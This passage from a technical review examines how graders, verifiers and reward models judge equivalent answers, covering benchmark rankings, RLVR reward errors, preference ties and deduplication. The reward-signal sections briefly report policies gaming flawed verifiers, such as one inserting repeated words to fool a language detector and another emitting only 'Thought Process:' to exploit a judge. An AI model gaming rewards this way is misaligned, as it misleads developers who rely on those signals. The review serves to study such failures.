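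5. Similar wording is not enough, because the meaning must fit the context.
6. Irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions are wrong.
7. A correct answer counts even if it is missing from the list.

The rules can conflict. One question asks for the Earth's primary source of energy, and the reference is "solar radiation from sun". The answer "solar energy from sun" is correct under rule 4 in the paper's worked examples, but the instructions for GPT-4 as a judge use it as an example of an incorrect answer under rule 5.

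Hired raters were given the rules and an example of each, but they disagreed on 801 (12.1%) of the 6,626 answers that two people judged. Some of these disagreements were surely careless mistakes. The 12.1% covers only answers that exact match had rejected, so it overstates the share of contested answers in a whole benchmark. If exact match accepted half of all answers, the same rate of disagreement would affect about 6% of the total.

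Kamalloo and colleagues found a similar rate without giving raters a reference. Two of the researchers judged 1,490 answers and disagreed on 202, or 13.6%. Most of the disagreements involved questions that asked for a list, had answers that change over time, or were ambiguous, such as one about the British corporate tax rate.

### When contested answers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Model A gives 700 answers that clearly match the reference and 60 contested ones, while model B gives 720 clear matches and 20 contested ones. All their other answers are clearly wrong.

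| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grader, who rejects all contested answers | 70% | 72% |
| Lenient grader, who accepts all contested answers | 76% | 74% |

The strict grader puts B first and the lenient one puts A first. If a grader accepts a share p of each model's contested answers, B's lead, counted in answers, is:

(720 + 20p) − (700 + 60p) = 20 − 40p

The lead disappears at p = 0.5, and A comes first if the grader accepts more than half of the contested answers. Giving half credit for each contested answer also affects the ranking, because both models would then score 73%. This matters for graders that score answers on a scale, such as the one in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024), which bases the score on entailment between the answer and the reference.

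In general, B stays ahead as long as:

gap in clear matches > p × (A's contested answers − B's contested answers)

Since p can't exceed 1, the ranking can't change whenever the gap in clear matches is larger than the difference in contested answers. In the example, the gap is 20 and the difference is 40, so the ranking depends on p. If B had 745 clear matches, the gap would be 45, and B would rank higher for every value of p.

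This condition assumes that the grader accepts the same share of both models' contested answers. That assumption can fail if the models' answers are contested for different reasons. Suppose A tends to leave the day out of dates and B tends to leave names out of lists. A grader who is lenient about dates but strict about lists could accept all 60 of A's contested answers and none of B's. A would then beat B by 760 points to 745. B is certain to stay ahead under every possible grader only if its lead in clear matches exceeds the total number of A's contested answers. If both models give the same contested answer to the same question, that answer can be left out of the total, because a consistent grader treats both models alike.

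A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of contested answers. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about two points if we treat their results as independent, so a two-point gap could be due to chance with any grader. With 100,000 questions in the same proportions, the standard error would be only 0.2 points, but B would still lead by two points under the strict grader and trail by two under the lenient one.

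### Rankings under different graders

The same arithmetic explains a reversal that Kamalloo and colleagues found when they graded 12 systems on 301 questions by hand. Under exact match, the best system was EMDR², a program that looks up documents, with 53.2%. OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 64 worked examples in its prompt, was second to last with 33.9%. Human grading raised EMDR² by 19.9 points and InstructGPT by 41.9. InstructGPT therefore gained 22.0 points more than EMDR², enough to close the original gap of 19.3 points and move into first place with 75.8% against 73.1%.

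Most of the answers behind this change were probably not contested. Exact match had rejected many answers that plainly meant the same as the reference, and it rejected far more of InstructGPT's than of other models'. Better graders made other mistakes. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it gave first place to InstructGPT without worked examples, which people had ranked below InstructGPT with worked examples. Without the examples, InstructGPT wrote long answers containing claims that the human graders couldn't trace to any source, and the automated judge often accepted those answers.

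*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a crude grader can leave rankings unchanged when it underrates every system by a similar amount. The paper compared human grades with word matching for five systems on two benchmarks. On TriviaQA, people gave every system between 7.4 and 8.1 points more than word matching did, so the order stayed the same. On Natural Questions, the increase ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points, and ChatGPT-3.5 overtook FiD, an older system that reads retrieved documents. The comparison wasn't quite even, because FiD's answers had to match a reference exactly, while the chat models' answers only had to contain one.

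*Judging the Judges* reports the most striking case of a stable ranking. Containment's verdicts often differed from people's on individual answers (chance-corrected agreement of 0.64), but it ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation of 0.99). The paper compares such a grader to a strict teacher who marks everyone down. But the models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and even a quite unreliable grader can tell such different models apart.

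Which capable language model serves as the judge usually matters less. In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark of questions about charts and tables in 24 languages. A program accepted exact matches, and a judge model decided whether the other answers were equivalent to the reference. For four of the 25 models tested, the researchers gave the same answers and instructions to three different judges.

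| Model that answered | Answers needing a judge | Score with GPT-6 Astra as judge | With GPT-5.5 | With Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 81.90 | 83.19 | 81.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 79.92 | 81.04 | 78.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 78.29 | 79.78 | 77.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 74.00 | 74.94 | 71.58 |

Replacing GPT-6 Astra with another judge changed the four models' scores by between −2.41 and +1.48 percentage points but did not change their ranking. GPT-5.5 gave all four models higher scores and Qwen gave all four lower scores, so much of the change cancelled out when the models were compared with each other. The score changes are net, so the judges may have disagreed on more individual answers than the totals suggest. Without human verdicts on the same answers, we can't tell which judge was right.

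Jiang and colleagues caution that they did not check the ranking of all 25 models. Models with closer scores might well have changed places. Kimi K3, for example, scored 79.2% with the usual judge, just behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Qwen as the judge, Gemini lost 1.14 points but GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.03. If Kimi K3 had lost as little as Astra, it would have overtaken Gemini.

The benchmark's 8,960 items are versions of only 128 questions, each in 70 combinations of languages, so a single contested reference answer could affect up to 70 items, or 0.8 points of a model's score.

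Other recent studies support the reply that changing the judge rarely changes a ranking. For *TutorCaseBench* (2026), three judge models graded the responses of 11 AI tutors. They agreed closely on single cases (kappa about 0.75), and their rankings of the tutors correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. That task uses a list of criteria instead of a reference answer, so it is only analogous. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 short answers. Gemini labelled most of the rest "partially" correct or "other", the labels where one would expect contested matches. The study excludes answers with these labels from its analysis, so its results hardly depend on the judge.

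*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) helps explain this stability. In its tests on open-ended exam questions, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the judges had the official answer. Removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the grades unreliable and too high.

This is good evidence that a benchmark doesn't need the most expensive judge. But judges given the same official answer and instructions also share any rules these contain for doubtful cases. If three models all follow a rule to accept numbers within 5%, their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same under a rule that requires exact figures. To test that, researchers have to change the rule and keep the same judge, as Haas and colleagues did with numerical ranges. But they report the effect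 of this change for only one model, so their figures don't show whether the ranges changed any ranking.

Their results do show how the treatment of hedged answers could change one. SimpleQA's overall score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. This works out as:

score = 2 × correct / (1 + attempted)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, for a score of 28.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% of all questions correctly, for a score of 28.2. If a grader counted a tenth of each model's unattempted questions as wrong answers, Claude would fall to 27.1, below Gemini, which would stay at 28.2. If the grader counted all of them as wrong, Claude would fall to 19.2, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 23.4, would also overtake it.

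## Whether contested matches distort reward signals in training

When a benchmark grader wrongly rejects an answer, the model's score falls but the model doesn't change. If a developer uses the same grade as a training reward, the model may stop giving that answer.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model in training writes several answers to a question, and a verifier compares each one with the reference answer, giving it a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common version of the method, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of four answers, those two score +1 and the other two score −1, so training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all four receive the same verdict, they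 all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Errors at a constant rate

Let ρ+ be the false-match rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ− the false-mismatch rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A policy with true accuracy *a* earns rewards from its correct answers at the rate 1 − ρ− and from its wrong ones at the rate ρ+:

expected reward = a(1 − ρ−) + (1 − a)ρ+ = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × a

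With ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.20, a policy that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.50, and one that is right 70% of the time earns 0.575. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.075, but the better policy still earns more. The better policy earns more whenever the two rates are the same for both policies and sum to less than 1. If the rates sum to exactly 1, every policy earns the same on average, and if they sum to more than 1, worse policies earn more.

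Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same dividing line from a mathematical model of GRPO. They also trained a small model to write Python code and added random errors to its rewards. Accuracy rose when the error rates added up to less than 1 and fell when they added up to more. In the mathematical model, errors with rates totaling less than 1 slow learning but don't change its final result.

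Verifier errors do more harm in real training runs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors. In one of these studies, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by only about four points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. False matches also did more damage than false mismatches. In the Python experiment, when the two error rates added up to 0.7, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false mismatches and 14.6 with mostly false matches, compared with 20.8 without errors.

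### Errors that depend on the wording

A verifier's errors can distort the reward if they depend on how the model words its answer. Suppose the verifier rejects all wrong answers but accepts correct ones 95% of the time in one wording and 60% of the time in another. A policy that is right 70% of the time and always uses the second wording has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. A policy that is right 50% of the time but always uses the first wording has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so training favours the less accurate policy. Even a policy that is always right can increase its reward by using the first wording more often, because its expected reward is 0.60 + 0.35*s*, where *s* is the share of its answers in that wording.

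Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors of this kind into a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common way of displaying formulas, the models dropped that format and ended up about as accurate as without the error. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. The false mismatches delayed learning and changed the wording but had little effect on accuracy, though this result depends on the model finding a wording that the verifier accepts.

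False matches did lasting harm in another experiment, where the verifier also accepted answers close to the right number. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so there was almost no difference in reward to learn from, and accuracy stalled. A rule that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to even worse results, so the initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues allowed errors of 10% or 100%, far more than the 1% to 5% margins that Haas and colleagues added to SimpleQA, so the experiment doesn't show that those smaller margins would be harmful in training.

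A trained model may settle on one wording even if the verifier rewards all wordings equally. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. A uniform style after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier rewarded that style more.

### Contested answers have no agreed reward

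The formula for expected reward includes the policy's true accuracy, which is undefined for contested pairs until someone chooses a criterion. Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 answers, of which 600 clearly match the reference, 300 are clearly wrong, and 100 give only the year where the reference has a full date. It accepts the 600 and rejects the rest. Its false-mismatch rate is zero if a bare year counts as wrong, but 14% (100 of 700) if it counts as right.

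The criterion also affects how much detail the model learns to give. Suppose a model knows that BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998, and its best guess at the exact date is right with probability *q*. If a wrong date earns nothing, the expected rewards are:

| Rule for a bare year when the reference has a full date | Answering "1998" | Answering with a full date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accept it | 1 | q |
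| Strict: reject it | 0 | q |
| Partial credit of c | c | q |

The lenient rule accepts "1998" in place of the full date, so training doesn't encourage the model to be more exact. Under the strict rule, even a full date with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "1998", so training encourages guessing. If "1998" gets partial credit *c*, the full date has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right, *q*, is greater than *c*. A developer who wanted exact dates only when the model was at least 80% sure could set *c* to 0.8, but a developer with a different use in mind might reasonably choose 0.3.

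A verifier that requires strict equivalence would also reject "1 October 1998" when the reference is "1998", so it would favour whatever level of detail the reference writer happened to choose.

Some developers penalise vagueness directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, reduces the reward when a caption contains more than an allowed number of expressions such as "possibly", "about" or "hard to tell". This makes it harder for the model to get a high score from the judge by hedging everything. But it can penalise "about" where the picture supports nothing more exact, and it would miss a year given alone, such as "1998", which is vague but contains none of these words.

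### How often verifiers reject correct answers

Many false mismatches don't involve contested meaning. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models then checked the rejected answers. Both judged about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and the researchers counted these as false mismatches. The paper's abstract presents 38.5% as a share of all answers, but that share is actually under 9%. The team reviewed 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and found only one that was wrong.

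The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference. Formatting differences, such as a missing space, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Most of these look like clear mistakes by the checker. The method also leaves out answers on which the two language models disagreed, where contested matches are most likely.

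These mistakes can waste training data. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked all eight attempts wrong on about half of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. The difference, about 15% of the problems, could have improved the policy, but these problems provided no training signal under GRPO because all eight attempts received the same reward.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. They compared policies trained with and without it, starting from two models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

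| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

TinyV's average gain of nearly three points is attractive because it added only 6% to the resources needed for training. Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the team chose because their answers are hard to check. Prime Verifier had also made false mismatches on the training problems, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary collection. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add false matches but not remove them. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-match rate is unreported.

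### Finding errors by rewriting the answers

Researchers can measure some verifier errors without asking people to judge whether answers match. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Some changes, such as adding a full stop after an expression, keep the meaning by construction, so any rejection is a false mismatch. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false match. Xin ran four verifiers on the results and collected 307,420 verdicts.

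| Verifier | Meaning-preserving rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| A cascade of text, numerical and symbolic checks | 87.3% | The program returned no verdict |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

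The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the meaning-preserving pairs, so a developer who switched from one to the other could change the reward for many answers without changing the policy.

Xin concludes that the errors come mainly from trivial text handling, not difficult mathematics. That conclusion depends partly on the mix of tests. About half of the meaning-preserving rewrites for Math-Verify's default setting changed only spaces and punctuation. The program rejected 37% of these and 37% of rewritten sets, but the tests included far fewer sets. Sets could be a much larger source of error in a course where many answers are sets.

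The audit also found that the cascade accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. These false matches occur because the cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. A policy might learn to exploit this, but Xin did not train one to find out.

Xin treats cases that depend on what a verifier is meant to accept as ambiguities in its specification rather than errors. These include units, which AutoVerifier handles with a learned rule, and scientific notation, which one verifier always accepted and another always rejected. Careful people would therefore agree about most of the certified errors. Unreduced fractions are an exception, because Xin counts 12/36 as equivalent to 1/3, but 12/36 would be wrong if the problem asked for lowest terms.

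### Correcting the reward

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model verifiers tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a mathematics test in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these error rates, a difference in accuracy produces a difference in expected reward that is 0.896 times as large with the rule-based checker and 0.502 times as large with the language model.

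Language-model verifiers can also make systematic errors that a policy learns to exploit. One judge tended to accept answers just because they opened like a piece of reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

If the error rates are known and constant, a simple calculation removes their effect on the average:

corrected reward = (reward − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

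If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted answer and −0.07 for a rejected one. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it after the rescaling.

Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward in one study with real verifiers, and by up to 6.7 points in another. One method failed when the references contained the model's own wrong answers, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. No study has tested these corrections against false matches that the policy can learn to trigger. A correction that uses a single average error rate also can't remove a preference for one wording. In the earlier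 example, the wording accepted 95% of the time would still receive a higher average reward than the one accepted 60% of the time.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data a developer sees during training is generally not enough to identify wrongly accepted answers. They add audits, in which an outside source says whether some of the answers are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers led to fewer accepted errors and more correct responses. An audit can reveal that a judge is accepting empty phrases, but it can't settle whether "1998" deserves a reward unless the auditor has a criterion for such cases.

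### Forced preferences between equivalent answers

Many requests have no reference answer. Developers then often ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the developer trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between the scores determines how often people choose A over B:

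P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose raters compare the responses "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A third prefer the short answer, a third prefer the sentence, and a third see no difference. If the form doesn't allow a tie, the last group has to choose. If they choose at random, each response gets half of the votes and the scores are equal. But if four in five of them pick the sentence, perhaps because it looks more complete, the sentence gets 60% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model then scores it ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, although both answers state the same fact.

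Training can greatly magnify this gap. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the initial odds of the sentence by exp(0.41 / β). If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the odds become about 58 to 1. The model then gives the sentence 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

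Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, recommend letting raters declare a tie and using an older extension of the model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ × exp(r_B))

Here θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. If the scores are equal and θ is 2, the model predicts that a third of raters will choose A, a third B, and a third a tie. These are the original shares in the Paris example, so the two answers correctly get the same score.

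Liu and colleagues prove that forcing raters to choose between tied answers makes real preferences look weaker. When θ is 2, a true gap of 1.10 appears as 0.99. The proof assumes that raters break ties at random. If they choose by style instead, as in the Paris example, the forced choice can create a preference that wasn't there.

Something similar may have happened in the training of an Indian language model. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers trained it against a judge model that always had to rank one response above the other. The model began to wrap short answers in sentences. On tests that ask for a short answer from a given text, its F1, a word-overlap score, fell by 24 to 38 points, even though its replies contained the answer about as often as before. "The capital of France is Paris" gets an F1 of 0.33 against the reference "Paris", after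 the scorer removes "the". The judge may have rated the longer replies as more helpful, not just broken ties in their favor, so allowing ties might not have prevented the change.

Other reward models instead tend to score shorter answers higher. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested one on the capital of Italy, and it scored "Rome" above both "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City".

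### Disagreement in preference data

Raters often declare ties when they can. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of responses, with two people per pair. In 20% of the comparisons, the rater had no preference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), who compared replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, rated the two replies about the same in 148 of 821 pairs (18%).

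Dsouza and Kovatchev examined whether disagreement comes from the responses, the raters or the form of the task. They had each person choose between paired responses and also rate each response separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct choice in only 60% of cases. In 28%, one method showed a preference and the other showed none, and in 12% the two favoured different responses. The pairs that divided raters most in one format were rarely the ones that divided them most in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format.

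This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also change their minds when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, but 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. Two raters per pair are also too few to identify the pairs that would divide a larger group. And Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately didn't define "quality", so each person could have judged by a different standard each time.

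In larger collections, some disagreement does come from the responses themselves. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed two sets of more than 10,000 response pairs each, with three to five raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

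| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste, and the other discusses the considerations in 356 words. Someone who wants a quick answer and someone who wants help choosing could easily prefer different responses.

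Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favour one response even when most raters call the pair a tie. On such pairs in MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.66 of winning, compared with 0.79 on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. The lowest possible figure is 0.5, because the researchers always used the response that the model favoured, but 0.66 is still a substantial preference. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority label reduced the figure for ties to 0.58.

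Keeping all the votes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model gives two responses equal scores both when raters have no preference and when half strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. This improved how well the models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

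Two answers can also tie without being equivalent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good but mean different things. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. The leading models of 2025 scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

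Some developers discard ties, as in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which keeps 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600 comparisons. Discarding ties avoids arbitrary labels, but the reward model is never trained on two answers that deserve the same score. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which made their verdicts less likely to change when only the wording changed. The developer still has to decide what counts as a paraphrase, including whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" should get the same score.

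## Counting distinct answers in deduplication and diversity measures

Counting the distinct answers in a collection is harder than comparing two answers, because the verdicts on all the pairs must be consistent with a partition, in which every answer belongs to exactly one group. This requires matching to be transitive, and several reasonable ways of matching answers are not transitive.

### When matching pairs don't form groups

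One example is the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, which accepts one-way entailment if there is no contradiction. Suppose a model gives three answers to the BSkyB question:

- a: "1 October 1998"
- b: "1998"
- c: "12 November 1998"

Each full date entails the year, so b matches both a and c. But a and c contradict each other, so they don't match. Numerical tolerances cause the same problem. If numbers within 5% of each other match, then 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108.

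Requiring entailment in both directions does not guarantee that judgments of sameness are transitive. Logical entailment is transitive, but the standard definition of textual entailment only requires a reader to find an inference most likely true, and small doubts can add up over several steps.

When matching isn't transitive, the number of groups depends on the procedure. For example, answer a may match b, and b may match c, while a doesn't match c. A simple program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches. In the order b, a, c, both later answers match b, so the result is one group. In the order a, c, b, the program starts a second group for c and then puts b with a. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with b give one group and the other four give two, although the answers and the judgments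 about which ones match are the same.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025), a benchmark of how varied a model's answers are, compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each group, so the count can change even if the order stays fixed. Suppose the program judges that b means the same as a and the same as c, but that a and c differ. In the order b, a, c, it puts a in b's group, then compares c with either b or a, with equal probability. It counts one group if it picks b and two if it picks a.

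Another procedure links every matching pair and counts any answers joined by a chain of links as one group. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) define their count of different answers this way in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. The order no longer matters, and a, b and c always form one group. But that group contains two dates that contradict each other, and a single false match can merge two groups. If five answers all differ and the judge wrongly matches 5% of pairs at random, the chance that at least one of the ten pairs is merged is 40%. With ten answers, which make 45 pairs, the chance is 90%.

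Some methods avoid the problem by changing what they compare or measure. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, removes only exact copies. Byte-for-byte identity is transitive, so every correct program gives the same result, but this method would keep both "Paris" and "It's Paris".

*GENIE* (2026) measures how unusual a story is by asking questions about its plot, setting and other features, and averaging how much the answers differ from those for other stories. This doesn't require sorting answers into groups. If a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1, the average difference among a, b and c is 1/3 in any order. However, an average difference is not a count, and a set with more distinct answers can have a lower average. Ten answers in groups of eight, one and one have an average difference of 0.38, while ten answers in two groups of five have 0.56.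 Averaging also doesn't remove disagreement about the pairs. When two people rated the similarity of 3,000 pairs of answers for *GENIE*, alpha was 0.59.

### Majority votes that contradict each other

Majority votes on each pair of answers can be inconsistent even if every rater sorts the answers into consistent groups. Suppose three raters see the answers "1 October 1998", "autumn 1998" and "1998". The first rater wants to know the season, so she groups the first two answers together. The second needs an exact date and groups the two vaguer answers together as equally unhelpful. The third wants only the year, so he treats all three as equivalent. The majority then judges "autumn 1998" equivalent to each of the other two answers, but judges those two different from each other.

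| | "1 October 1998" and "autumn 1998" | "autumn 1998" and "1998" | "1 October 1998" and "1998" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who wants the season | Same | Different | Different |
| Rater who needs the exact date | Different | Same | Different |
| Rater who wants the year | Same | Same | Same |
| Majority | Same | Same | Different |

Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the risk of contradictory verdicts. If 90% of raters say answers A and B match and 90% say B and C match, as few as 80% may say A and C match. A 90% threshold would then count A and C as different, even though it counts both as the same as B. Only requiring unanimity removes the risk, because a consistent rater who matches A with B and B with C must also match A with C.

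Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986), in *Aggregation of equivalence relations*, proved a general version of this result. They considered several attributes that each divide the same items into groups, but the mathematics is the same if the attributes are raters. Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010), in *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, explain the conditions on the combined partition:

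- Whether two items match depends only on the raters' verdicts on those two items.
- If every rater puts two items together, the combined partition does too, and if every rater separates them, so does the combined partition.

With three or more items, the only rules that always meet these conditions are those that match two items exactly when every rater in some fixed set matches them. The set could be a single rater, whose partition then decides everything. If the rule has to treat all raters alike, the set must include everyone, so one dissenter can split any group. Transitivity can't fail with only two items, so a benchmark that compares each answer with one reference can safely use majority votes.

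Unanimity is a poor rule for a large panel. If 11 raters each wrongly separate 5% of equivalent pairs, and their mistakes are independent, all 11 will judge only 57% of those pairs equivalent. Adding raters would therefore increase the count of distinct answers.

Dimitrov and colleagues also study the opposite rule, which joins two items if any chosen rater does, then merges all items linked by a chain of these joins. With one rater who wants the season and another who wants the exact date, this rule puts all three answers in one group, while unanimity gives three groups and each rater alone counted two. The single group includes both "1 October 1998" and "1998", which neither rater considers a match.

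Consensus clustering does not require deciding each pair separately. Endriss and Grandi mention it as one case of combining several graphs into a compromise. In one version, a program looks for the partition that disagrees with the raters' partitions on the fewest pairs in total. This always produces proper groups, but several partitions may tie. For the three raters in the table, each rater's own partition has four disagreements in total, while putting every answer in its own group has five. This three-way tie leaves open whether there are one or two different answers. A fourth rater who wanted the season would break the tie in favour of two.

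A researcher who needs only the number of groups doesn't have to combine the raters' partitions. Counting the groups separately for each rater gives 2, 2 and 1 here, which is more informative than a compromise chosen from tied options.

### Copies of test questions in training data

A test item counts as leaked if it matches at least one training text, whatever else that text matches, so checking a benchmark for leakage does not require sorting texts into groups of duplicates. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) checked 83 software engineering benchmarks against the public training data of StarCoder, a code-writing model.

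The comparison covered about 1.7 trillion pairs, far too many for people to read. A program therefore cut each text into two-token pieces and flagged about 6,700 pairs in which the shared pieces made up at least 70% of all the distinct pieces in the two texts. Two annotators with programming experience then independently labeled each flagged pair as unrelated, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, or exact copies. A third person settled disagreements.

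Kappa was 0.94 for the four labels and 0.96 when the team reduced them to "duplicate" and "not duplicate". This is higher than any of the kappas for paraphrase annotation, probably in large part because of the overlap filter. The annotators saw only pairs that already shared most of their wording, so they had to spot a meaningful change in nearly identical text rather than recognise the same idea in different words. The guidelines also gave them a concrete standard by defining two pieces of code as equivalent if they achieve the same functionality, even with renamed variables. Repetition may have helped too, since one benchmark, SWE-Bench, supplied 2,175 of the flagged pairs, and only 221 of these were duplicates.

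The annotators confirmed 1,950 of the flagged pairs as duplicates, a little under 30%, so lopsided labels don't explain the high kappa. It is good evidence that people can agree on what counts as a copy, but we can infer little from it about whether they would agree on what counts as a rephrased test question.

A rephrased question may never reach the annotators. "Write a function that returns the largest number in a list" and "Given an array of integers, find its maximum" ask for almost the same program but share no two-word sequence. Zhou and colleagues define leakage to include semantically equivalent items, so their leakage rates should be treated as lower bounds. The rates averaged 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++, but the rate for QuixBugs, a small set of program repair tasks, was 100%.

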